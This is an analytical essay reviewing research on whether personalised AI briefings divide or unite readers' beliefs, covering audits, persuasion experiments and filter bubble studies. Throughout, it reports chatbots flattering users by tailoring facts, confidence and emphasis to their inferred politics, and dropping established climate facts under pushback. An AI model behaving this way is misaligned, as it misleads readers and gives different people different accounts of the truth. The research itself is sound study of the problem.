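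*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to agree with the user's opening view in 60% to 90% of conversations. The paper says the chatbots accommodated extreme and confrontational personas most overall, but with four of the five personas, they agreed least often when the tone was cranky. It was mostly the chatbots that changed position. GPT-4o judged from the transcripts that, in most conditions, the persona kept its position in more than 85% of conversations.

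The figure sounds worse than it is, though, because the persona itself judged when it had won, and a chatbot could accept many of its opinions without flattery. For example, a chatbot could consistently agree with the centrist that vaccines are broadly safe and with the mainstream conservative that elections should be secure and transparent. It is harder to excuse a chatbot that agreed with the liberal that vaccine conspiracies seriously threaten public health and also with the populist that calling vaccine scepticism "misinformation" is a form of censorship.

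ChatGPT expressed less confidence in the security of the 2020 elections when addressing conservatives, and its number differed even between the two conservative personas. Grok showed a similar pattern, but its averages stayed above 75 for every persona on elections, above 90 on warming and above 95 on vaccines. So a populist and a progressive would both have learned that the elections were probably secure, but would have had different ideas of how certain that was.

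The answers in words moved less than the numbers, and on only one topic did they move much.

| Question | What the researchers counted | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | A plain "no" | About 60–70% for the far-right persona, over 85% for centrists and liberals | About 65% for the far-right persona, about 75% for liberals |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | A plain "no" | Practically 100% for everyone | Over 90% for most, about 85–90% for the far-right persona in two tones |
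| What is the main cause of global warming? | Any mention of natural causes | Mostly under 10%, with no political pattern | Under 20%, slightly more for conservatives |

If a model answers a question about illegal voting with a plain "no" 65% of the time for the far-right persona and 85% of the time for a centrist, and each answer varies independently, both would read a plain "no" 55% of the time. Two centrists would both read one 72% of the time.

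None of the remaining answers was "yes". They typically mentioned concerns or allegations and then said that investigations had found no evidence, or they denied "widespread fraud" without a flat "no". Most still stated the fact, but in weaker wording. Some of the gap may come from the coding, which used phrases such as "no evidence" to put answers in one category and "concerns" to put them in the other, although an answer can easily contain both.

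It is also unclear what the chatbots were reacting to. The populist had just spent a conversation arguing that officials brush aside worries about non-citizen voting, and a chatbot might hedge in response to that argument whoever made it. Bisbee and colleagues attribute the differences to inferred ideology, but one of their own checks suggests that the argument mattered. When GPT-4o saw only a persona's opening statements, it often confused the two conservatives and mislabelled many of the populist's statements as far-left. Bisbee and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT picks up subtler cues than an explicit label, but a simpler explanation is that it had the whole argument to respond to.

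The audit also doesn't show why the answers on elections changed and those on vaccines did not. Bisbee and colleagues think the difference depends on how much room a question leaves for hedging, and on how much a company risks if its chatbot seems to spread medical misinformation. However, each topic had only one question in words, and the election question asked about "many" illegal immigrants, which is more open to argument than the vaccine question's "more harm than good". A fair comparison would need several wordings per topic.

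### Real users

Bisbee and colleagues say their estimates are an upper bound on the effect in ordinary use. A scripted persona expresses its politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so its politics are easier to infer.

They looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English-language conversations between users and older versions of ChatGPT. In the political conversations, they scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (wholly liberal) to +1 (wholly conservative), leaving out conversations where the user had asked for a particular point of view. Across 7,674 conversations, each one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in ChatGPT's. The figure hardly changed when they compared conversations on the same topic, and it rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user.

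This shows that ChatGPT picks up framing from real people. It is weak evidence that ChatGPT also changes the facts it gives them, since anyone who answers a question about the "death tax" may repeat the phrase out of politeness. The sample was also unbalanced, with 39 users who called themselves liberal and only three who called themselves conservative.

CITP's audit comes closer to normal use. In the four days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked their own ChatGPT accounts political questions. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale without being told whether memory had been on.

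With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The answers differed in emphasis, and CITP found no substantial change in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. These results are preliminary, and other information available to the model may have partly personalised the memory-off answers, but the measured shift is much smaller than the divided realities that *AI Pandering* describes.

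The two audits measured different things, so both may be right. CITP isolated the effect of memory. Its participants did not argue with the chatbot before asking, and they used questions from political scientists instead of phrasing their own. For someone who asks a neutral question and reads the answer, the adjustment currently looks slight. Someone who first spends twenty minutes making a case is closer to Bisbee and colleagues' personas, and people preparing for a debate or negotiation may well do that.

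### A slant that enters before the model writes

Many AI systems search for documents and then write from what they find. The search component is called a retriever. Most modern retrievers convert the query and each document into a long list of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the query's wording leans politically, the retriever may return articles with the same lean, and even a model with no sycophancy would then write from slanted material.

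Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six retrievers on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. They had a model write 3,723 pairs of queries about the same aspect of the same story, with one query in each pair leaning left and the other right. On a proposed minimum wage, for example, one query asked how it would benefit low-income workers and the other what it would cost small businesses. They then subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten results from the share of right-leaning ones.

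All six retrievers returned more articles that matched the query's political lean. The same happened with 2,552 real questions from two political forums on Reddit. Most of the gap in the paired queries remained after Tang and colleagues adjusted for wording. A simple classifier could also identify the lean from the query's numerical representation.

Some of this is good searching, because a person who asks about costs to small businesses should get articles about them, and these will more often come from the right. But relevance doesn't justify another of the paper's findings. When Tang and colleagues rewrote health questions with features of African American Language, every retriever ranked the doctor's correct answer lower than it did for the mainstream English version, although both askers needed the same answer.

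Tang and colleagues tested only search. Nguyen, Dutta and colleagues found that giving language models articles from left- or right-leaning outlets significantly changed what they wrote about immigration and crime reduction. A council clerk who asks how the reservoir would protect homes and a union researcher who asks how much farmland it would destroy may therefore start from different documents, before any model infers anything about either of them.

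### What stored history does to an answer

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT eight questions using their two accounts and a third with no stored opinions. They also tried entering the opinions as custom instructions, a setting where users describe themselves. None of the opinions were about the climate.

When asked how climate change affects the world, ChatGPT gave every user much the same answer, covering environmental damage, economic disruption and, in most versions, health. When asked for the world's three biggest problems, it put climate change first for the Democrat and for the user with no stored opinions. For the Republican with memory, it put "environmental degradation" third. For the Republican with custom instructions, it left climate off the list and put technological disruption and misinformation third. It recommended action on climate change in the Democrat's list, and sustainable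 practices "without sacrificing human dignity" in one of the Republican's.

The study is small, with only one answer per condition for most questions. When the researchers asked for recent news on two different days, the same account received mostly different stories. The lists might also come out in a different order on a second try. But the contrast fits Bisbee and colleagues' result, and it matters for briefings because both readers would get the same facts about the climate if they asked, but only one would have a reason to ask. The model is again selecting facts, as it does when a reader states a role, but here the readers stated nothing about themselves.

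A user's stored history can also make a model's answers false. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied factual questions whose answers should not depend on who asks. They counted an error as caused by personalisation if the model answered correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. For example, a clerk who has asked about one reservoir for weeks might ask about another and get the first one's figures. Answers became less accurate as the researchers included more history. They attribute this to overlap between the user's history and the relevant knowledge in the model's internal representations, so that a shift towards the history disturbs the knowledge.

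The researchers then tested what a learner would take away. Small language models played users who did not know the answer, and larger models taught them in conversation, with or without a stored user history. The simulated learners' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had the history. This suggests a problem with the teachers' text, but a small language model is a poor stand-in for a person, who might notice that something was off. All the teachers were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far weaker than current commercial ones, and the questions were general knowledge with no political content. Errors of this kind separate readers even when they flatter nobody, because each person's history produces different mistakes.

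### The reader a model presumes

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a model answers neutrally when the prompt contains no clues about the reader. Researchers usually measure a model's politics with a questionnaire, and the results usually come out left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models three such questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses, varying only who claimed to be asking.

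The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive survey questions when the asker gave no introduction. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when each question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat. By the paper's main measure, which compares the models' answers with the spread of answers in each party, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The shift to the right was also larger by the simple count of questions, though by a smaller ratio.

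One explanation is that the models already assume the person asking is left-leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on 30 questions by asking the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the person gave no introduction, compared with 87% for a self-declared progressive and 19% for a self-declared conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. A standard test of political bias may therefore partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to the tester.

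Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models' reports about an asker are weak evidence of what drives their answers. They also concede that some of the shift may come from following instructions, since a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. They counter that the models that started furthest left shifted the most to the right. But six models are a small sample, and a model that starts further left also has more room to move right.

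The initial leftward lean is real either way, but it is a poor guide to what a conservative user will read. If a model writes for an assumed reader when the prompt doesn't describe one, even a supposedly untailored briefing is tailored to that reader, who may not resemble the person reading it.

### Which facts held steady

Direct questions about settled science got the most stable answers. Whether a user seemed to be on the left or the right, the chatbots said that human activity is warming the planet and that vaccines do not do more harm than good. Even these answers may change when users push back. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts under such pressure. Bisbee and colleagues' personas argued about vaccines but not about the climate, so they tested the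 chatbots' vaccine answers harder than their climate answers.

On the 2020 elections, the models mostly kept the core fact but changed how confidently they stated it. Whether a topic is political does not seem to determine how much models adjust. The UNICAMP study that La Banca describes gave 21 models a Brazilian user's political position, and all of them shifted towards it. They shifted more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, which the researchers tentatively attribute to safety rules that companies impose in training. Models were least steady on elections in the American audit, but in Brazil they were among the steadier on the related subject of democratic institutions. The difference may reflect the country, the models or the questions, and nobody has yet run the same test in both places.

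The content varied most where there was no single right answer, such as which newspapers to read, which problems to put first, and what to do about them. A briefing consists largely of such choices. Every reader should get the same answer to "Would the reservoir cut the flood risk?", but when a reader asks "What should I know about the reservoir?", the model has to decide whether to mention the cheaper floodplain option and how much doubt to attach to the rainfall projections.

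## Whether different briefings lead to different beliefs

Readers who get different facts may still end up with the same beliefs. The council, for instance, may already have heard about the farm closures from a neighbour. For over a decade, researchers have studied this gap between what people see and what they think, mostly in the debate about filter bubbles.

### The filter bubble

Eli Pariser, an internet activist, popularized the term "filter bubble" with the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser had asked two friends to search Google for "BP" during the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One got news about the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser feared that such selection would shut people into separate worlds. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) recounts others' objections that people avoid opposing views less than the theory implied, and that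 some actively look for them.

Web search was less personalised than Pariser's anecdote suggested. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues had 200 people run the same queries from their own Google accounts and compared the results with a control. Personalisation changed 11.7% of the results on average, leaving a far larger overlap than the reservoir briefings have. In tests with artificial accounts, only the user's location and being logged in produced measurable differences.

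Social media feeds vary far more between users, so they are a harder test. Around the 2020 American election, Meta and outside academics altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and cut the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight attitude measures detectably changed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their attitudes and political knowledge hardly changed.

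Newer experiments have had conflicting results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people slanted video recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and found little short-term effect on their opinions. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching users from a chronological feed to X's ranked one for seven weeks moved their opinions to the right. Switching other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the switch.

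This makes the Meta experiments less reassuring, since they took something away from people who had already used it for years. But it gives little support to the filter bubble hypothesis, because the average shift on X was in one direction, and a personalised system can move a whole population the same way.

### What changes when the system writes the text

A feed ranks items that exist independently of the reader. Two people may see different articles, but if they see the same one, they have read the same words and can talk about it. A system that writes a new answer for each reader doesn't guarantee this. *Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a colleague tells a woman called Maya about a documentary on an Everest disaster. Maya has seen one too, but a system generated hers for her alone, and she doesn't ask whether the two films were the same. The council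 and the union could likewise both say they had "read the briefing on the reservoir" without asking whether they had read the same text.

Politics is also only a small part of most feeds, and people have many other sources on a presidential election, whereas a briefing is entirely about the question at hand. A councillor may have no other source on the rainfall projections and no earlier opinion about them. The weak effects of feeds on settled political attitudes are therefore little evidence about the beliefs people first form from a briefing.

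Written answers could also help, because a summary of many documents can put unwelcome points in the same paragraph as welcome ones, whereas someone who picks articles from a list can skip the unwelcome ones. Sarkar adds that personalisation could train people to weigh evidence, for instance by showing each person conflicting evidence on the points where they are weakest. The main lesson of the older research still applies, which is that different exposure is poor evidence of different beliefs until someone has measured the beliefs.

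### Readers who steer the answer themselves

In an early experiment on AI search, Sharma and colleagues asked 115 people to look into one of three disputed American questions (universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief) and then write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on balanced collections, with 18 supporting, 20 opposing and 9 neutral documents per topic.

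People who used the chatbots asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion. Users asked even more one-sided questions when that opinion matched their own.

In the first experiment, nobody had slanted the model or the documents, so the extra bias came from how people behave when they can converse instead of typing keywords. Conversation may strengthen the effect that Tang and colleagues found in search, where the lean of a query shaped the results. But Sharma and colleagues' finding is about what people asked, and it doesn't show that they came to believe different things. The chatbots of 2023 were also much less capable than current ones.

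### Does a personal fit persuade?

The largest test suggests that tailored briefings change beliefs only slightly more than generic ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with models that tried to persuade them. Personalising the arguments increased their effect by less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion and better prompts had much larger effects, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) also note in *Tailored to you*. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims and also made more false ones.

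*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a larger role for personal data. In the study, 900 Americans held short debates with either a person or GPT-4, and some of the debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and party. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant, and human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same facts.

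The results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with people, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised and generic versions of the AI's own arguments, across many models and with a far larger sample. The second comparison is more relevant to briefings. Still, the answer may depend on the setting. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier study in which messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics were clearly more influential than unmatched ones, in both marketing and politics.

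In all of these experiments, the model argued for an assigned side, so the results cannot settle whether tailoring divides people. If a model gave the council and the union different arguments for the reservoir and convinced both, it would bring them closer together. Tailored briefings divide readers only if they move them towards different conclusions. If facts persuade more than personal fit does, which findings a briefing includes probably matters more than whether its tone suits the reader.

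Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran one of the few experiments that lasted longer than a single sitting. Over five days, 992 people had a 15- to 20-minute conversation each day with a model that had a memory of their earlier conversations, a profile of them from a survey, or no information about them. Participants' views of how competent, useful and close the AI was changed mostly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

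The conversations covered relationship topics such as setting boundaries, and the researchers did not examine whether participants developed different beliefs about public facts. They planned the study to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than many effects in political research. The trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that personalisation quickly transforms how people relate to an AI, but it provides very little information about briefings.

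### Flattered people who moved closer together

The most direct evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to share with a stranger, how to invest money, and whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Each decision went as follows:

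1. The participant read a description of the problem and had to answer two questions about it correctly.
2. The participant said which way they were leaning.
3. The participant either went straight to the decision or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot's opening message from the user normally included the leaning.
4. The participant decided.

Some conversations used a chatbot with an ordinary level of sycophancy, and others used one instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions.

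The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument with someone who already leaned toward the side it supported, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the two sides' choices closer together. They were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot and about 0.22 closer after a conversation, a reduction of roughly a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of the individual results were statistically significant even by a lenient standard. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% had expected the two sides to move apart.

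The more sycophantic chatbot, which drew 77% of its arguments from the user's own side, left the gap about where it was without any chatbot. So flattery does push people apart, but at its usual level something else outweighs it, which Conlon and Schwardmann think is information. Even a flattering answer with 38% of its arguments from the other side will often include a point the reader had not considered, and people are more likely to have overlooked arguments against their own leaning. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Longer thinking time does not seem to explain the effect, because the gap shrank less when the chatbot gave more one-sided arguments.

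People's views ended up closer together, but they also became more certain of their decisions, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. This is a mixed result for anyone who has to negotiate afterwards.

For briefings, the most important limit is that all participants had read and understood the same description before the chatbot said anything. The chatbot could add arguments but couldn't leave out any of these shared facts, whereas a briefing that replaces its source can. The decisions also involved little party loyalty, and unlike the personas in Bisbee and colleagues' audit, the participants did not spend twenty minutes arguing their case first.

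Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models did not change attitudes, but models instructed to flatter or challenge the user sometimes did. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that talking to an opposing chatbot shifted people's opinions more than talking to either of two other kinds. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, describes an experiment in which a chatbot took a party's side and either agreed or disagreed with Democrats and Republicans on an issue of their choice.

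In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel object that such results come from chatbots that researchers built to challenge people. They expect commercial products to have the opposite effect. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason to make its product pleasant and agreeable. They compare this with Facebook, which began ranking posts by engagement without intending to polarise anyone.

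Conlon and Schwardmann's data are some evidence against this forecast. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and the researchers saw no clear rise in sycophancy over time across 54 other models. But a preference formed after three minutes on someone else's decision problem may not predict which product a person uses every evening for a year. Brady and Finkel's argument also concerns incentives that had only just appeared when Conlon and Schwardmann collected their data.

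### The case for convergence

Some writers expect AI to reduce fragmentation. If millions of people get answers from a handful of similar models, they may agree on more facts than they did when each followed a different feed.

The philosopher Dan Williams has made the best-known version of this argument. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he thinks social media helped populists more by exposing voters to opinions that established media had kept out than by fooling them. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his argument that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". On this account, AI can do this without persuading anybody, as long as people use it to look things up and companies keep training it on broadly the same body of expert writing.

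Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that unify a population's sense of reality from media that fragment it. The printing press fragmented it because readers could compare texts and see contradictions. American network television unified it, and in the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. Matthews groups language models with television, giving the example of an argument on X about a federal immigration agent who had shot a woman in her car. Users asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said no, which annoyed many conservatives, and Matthews got similar answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini.

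Matthews claims that the models behave in much the same way for everyone "until you prompt them or give them context", and he names sycophancy as his main doubt. A quick question typed into an empty window mostly meets that condition, but a briefing often doesn't, because the prompt supplies context.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason, which is that AI companies earn much of their money from lawyers, bankers and consultants, who need accurate answers. Kotran's forecast differs from Brady and Finkel's because it starts from a different customer, and companies that sell both subscriptions and advertisements have both kinds of customer. Kotran also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information and a quarter use them daily, which is enough people for either hypothesis to matter.

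### What Burn-Murdoch's simulation can show

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to quantify the idea in March 2026. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in *UnHerd* (2026), he used language models to play users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. He calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's position. The simulated public moved towards moderate, expert-aligned views.

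The simulated convergence is due in large part to the formula. Suppose two users hold opinions at 10 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each moves a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot gives both of them an answer at 50, they move to 18 and 82, and the gap between them falls from 80 points to 64. If it flatters them a little and answers at 30 and 70, they move to 14 and 86, and the gap falls to 72. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's two answers are further apart than the users were initially. The simulation could therefore show convergence even if the chatbot were quite sycophantic.

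Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% figure has no sound basis. He says Burn-Murdoch took it from Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion research, in which the models' task was to change people's minds, and applied it to ordinary conversations. He also says the simulation ignores sycophancy. That seems only partly fair, since the users who stated their views gave the chatbots views they could flatter. The larger problem is that the calculation relies on an assumption about how people respond. Real readers may ignore answers they dislike, in which case only the flattered readers would change their views.

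The simulation's real finding is that the chatbots' answers were evidently less spread out than public opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence than the simulation for the other half of the argument, that people's views converge, because actual people in it moved closer together by about the amount Burn-Murdoch assumed.

### How far the models agree

AI can give people common facts only if different systems give similar answers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined about 1.67 million requests, made between February and September 2025, in which X users asked Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reports that users' most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?"

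*@Grok Is This True?* compared the bots' verdicts on 100 of these posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a professional 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while two professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X and did not differ significantly from a second professional. So the claim that Grok resembles the professionals is roughly right for those versions but overstated for the bot. Resembling the professionals is also a modest standard, given how often they disagreed.

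The two bots gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third they differed less sharply, presumably with one more definite than the other. Somebody had doubted all the posts in the sample, so the bots should agree more often on everyday facts.

Renault and colleagues also tested whether people believe the bots. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the check carried Grok's name, however, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Perplexity's name had no such effect. The parties had already sorted themselves on X, where Republicans were more likely to ask Grok and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Two models can therefore give the same answer and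 still leave people divided, if each side trusts only one of them. (Grok's replies on X are at least public, so both sides can see the same text.)

On questions of opinion, even models with opposite branding lean the same way. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six models. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Grok did so in 40% and Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, in 50%. Both leaned left more often than right. Shared training data is a likely reason. But Google's Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, so a reader who asks Gemini about the death penalty gets a fuller account of the dispute than one who asks GPT-5.5. Grok's answer on transgender rights gave only the right-leaning side and matched the public position of its owner, Elon Musk, which suggests that an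 owner can change a model's position on a chosen topic.

### How narrow the common stock is

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied AI answers are. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, in 200 different ways per topic. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

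To score the variety, they borrowed a measure that ecologists use to compare species in different habitats. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of all claims that fall into each group, the score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The score can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. A system that makes 100 different claims equally often scores 100, but it scores far less if it repeats a few of them most of the time.

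Every system scored lower on diversity than a simple baseline, the top 40 pages of a Google search for the topic. The best system, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 and the search pages averaged 3,110, so the search pages were at least 18.7% more diverse than any system's answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the gap as "18.7 per cent less" for GPT-5, but the drop from 3,110 to 2,621 is about 16%. Letting a system search the web made its answers more varied. Larger models gave less varied answers than small ones, but most model families became more varied over the three years the study covers.

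The gap with web search is weaker evidence for convergence than it seems, because the study measures how much one system's answers vary over many questions, not how many claims two readers share. By the study's totals, an average answer contains about 41 claims. If GPT-5's 2,621 claims were all equally likely, two such answers would share fewer than one claim on average (41 × 41 ÷ 2,621 ≈ 0.6). The real overlap is higher, because every system repeats some broad points about a topic very often, and the study's grouping sometimes counts two wordings of the same claim as different claims. Readers therefore probably share a small core of basic statements, while many other claims differ from one answer to the next. None of the questions told the model who was asking, so any tailoring to the reader would add to these differences.

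A common core also has a cost, because any mistake in it reaches everyone at once.

### Rival national and partisan models

The convergence argument assumes that people can choose among similar models, which governments may not allow. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, argues that states increasingly treat control over AI as control over what counts as true, and warns of national "LLM bubbles". The Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor questions about the war in Ukraine, often with a reply that the topic can't be discussed for the time being. China's DeepSeek declines sensitive questions about Chinese politics. Journalists' tests suggest that Russian and Chinese models also avoid subjects that are sensitive in the other country. Russia's government has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

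Asmolov calls the result epistemic fragmentation. It separates countries, whereas the fragmentation Milano and colleagues describe in advertising separates individuals. Russians would share a baseline with other Russians, so within each country the effect would look like convergence. A split between countries matters most for diplomats and least for a town council.

The article is a commentary, and Asmolov acknowledges that the evidence is partial. Some of it also doesn't fit a simple division between national models. American models gave distorted answers to politically sensitive questions when asked in Chinese, so a single model can divide its readers by language. When Wright and colleagues asked in English about other countries' history and public figures, the answers matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local one for five of eight countries. A German and an American who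 both ask in English may agree with each other and differ from Germans who read about the same event in German.

In a democracy, partisan models are the nearest equivalent. Arya's answers suggest that it is hard to make a model partisan just by announcing that it is. Grok's answer on transgender rights suggests that a determined owner can still make one partisan topic by topic. For now, American users seem to be divided more by which models they trust than by differences in the models' answers.

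### Common facts, different weights

The two hypotheses are partly about different things, so both can be right. On well-documented facts, the evidence favors convergence. The leading models learn from similar material and mostly give similar answers to direct questions, and people who consult them become somewhat more accurate. The audits of model output favor fragmentation when it comes to what a model puts first, what it leaves out and how certain it sounds. On this reading, the council and the union would both believe that the reservoir cuts the flood risk, but would still disagree about how certain that is and whether it is the main point.

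The evidence that readers' beliefs diverge is much weaker than the evidence that the briefings do. No experiment described here gave opposing readers different AI briefings and then compared what they believed, fact by fact. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, and the persuasion experiments measured agreement with a single position. Readers may correct for differences in emphasis, or forget them within a day.

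The hypotheses also rest on different comparisons, which I suspect explains much of the disagreement between their supporters. Williams and Matthews compare AI with social media, while Conlon and Schwardmann compare it with no advice. A council that used to circulate one paper should compare AI briefings with that paper. Tailored briefings could easily leave people's beliefs closer together than a social media feed would, but further apart than a shared document would.

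### An experiment that could separate them

A suitable experiment would take an unfamiliar local question with a fixed list of findings, such as the reservoir, and recruit people who lean in opposite directions. It would assign them at random to four groups:

- people who read only a one-paragraph description of the question
- people who all read the same AI briefing
- people who each get a separate briefing from a model that knows nothing about them
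- people who each get a separate briefing from a model that knows their role and has their past conversations.

After the briefings, everyone would say whether they believe each finding, how sure they are, how much it matters, and whether they think the other side knows it. The study would then measure the gap between the two sides on each answer. Average movement would not show whether the sides had diverged, since both could move a long way in the same direction.

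| Hypothesis | Expected gap between the two sides |
|---|---|
| Convergence | Smaller with any briefing than with the description alone, and about equal in the three briefing groups |
| Fragmentation | Larger with tailored briefings than with the same briefing or untailored ones, and perhaps larger than with the description alone |
| Common facts, different weights | About equal across the briefing groups for belief, but larger with tailored briefings for certainty and importance |

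The untailored group shows how much of the gap comes from chance differences between separately written briefings. Another version could let readers ask their own follow-up questions, which Sharma and colleagues' results suggest would widen the gap. A third could give the two sides rival models.

Such a study is affordable. If each person answered once, it would need about 800 people from each side in each group, or some 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 standard deviation difference between any two groups in the gap between the sides. Conlon and Schwardmann needed fewer people because each person made ten decisions. Their experiment had one group that got only the description and another that got something close to tailored advice. It had no group in which everyone read the same page, the arrangement a council gives up when its members start asking for their own briefings.

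## How a group decides when its members hold different facts

When councillors each ask for their own briefing, they lose a shared source of information, but one bad briefing can no longer mislead them all. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how they then decide. Having different information often helps a group that votes without discussion. Talking before the vote should increase that benefit, but often doesn't.

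### Nine briefings or one

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority gets a yes-or-no question right. Suppose nine councillors vote on whether the reservoir would pay for itself. Each is right 60% of the time, and one councillor's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least five of the nine are right is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k) ≈ 0.73,

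where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k councillors out of nine. With 101 councillors the figure is about 98%. This is the jury theorem. If all nine instead rely on one briefing that is right 60% of the time, they vote the same way and the majority is right 60% of the time, however many of them there are.

A shared briefing can still outperform nine separate briefings that are each right 60% of the time, but it has to be right more than 73% of the time. An agency that puts all its effort into a single report may well reach that accuracy.

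The nine briefings must also err independently, which is unlikely if they come from one model or from several trained on similar material. If the briefings are all right or all wrong together half the time and err independently the other half, the majority is right about 67% of the time. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its individual members when each is usually wrong. If each of the nine members is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, so on a subject where models share a misconception, adding readers makes the wrong result more likely.

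Condorcet assumed that members want the same thing and vote on their own information alone. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, restate a modern version of his result that needs neither assumption. In this version, voters may differ in how much evidence they want before they back a policy, and may consider how others will vote, but a large election still has the outcome it would have if everyone knew the truth.

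### Groups talk about what everyone already knows

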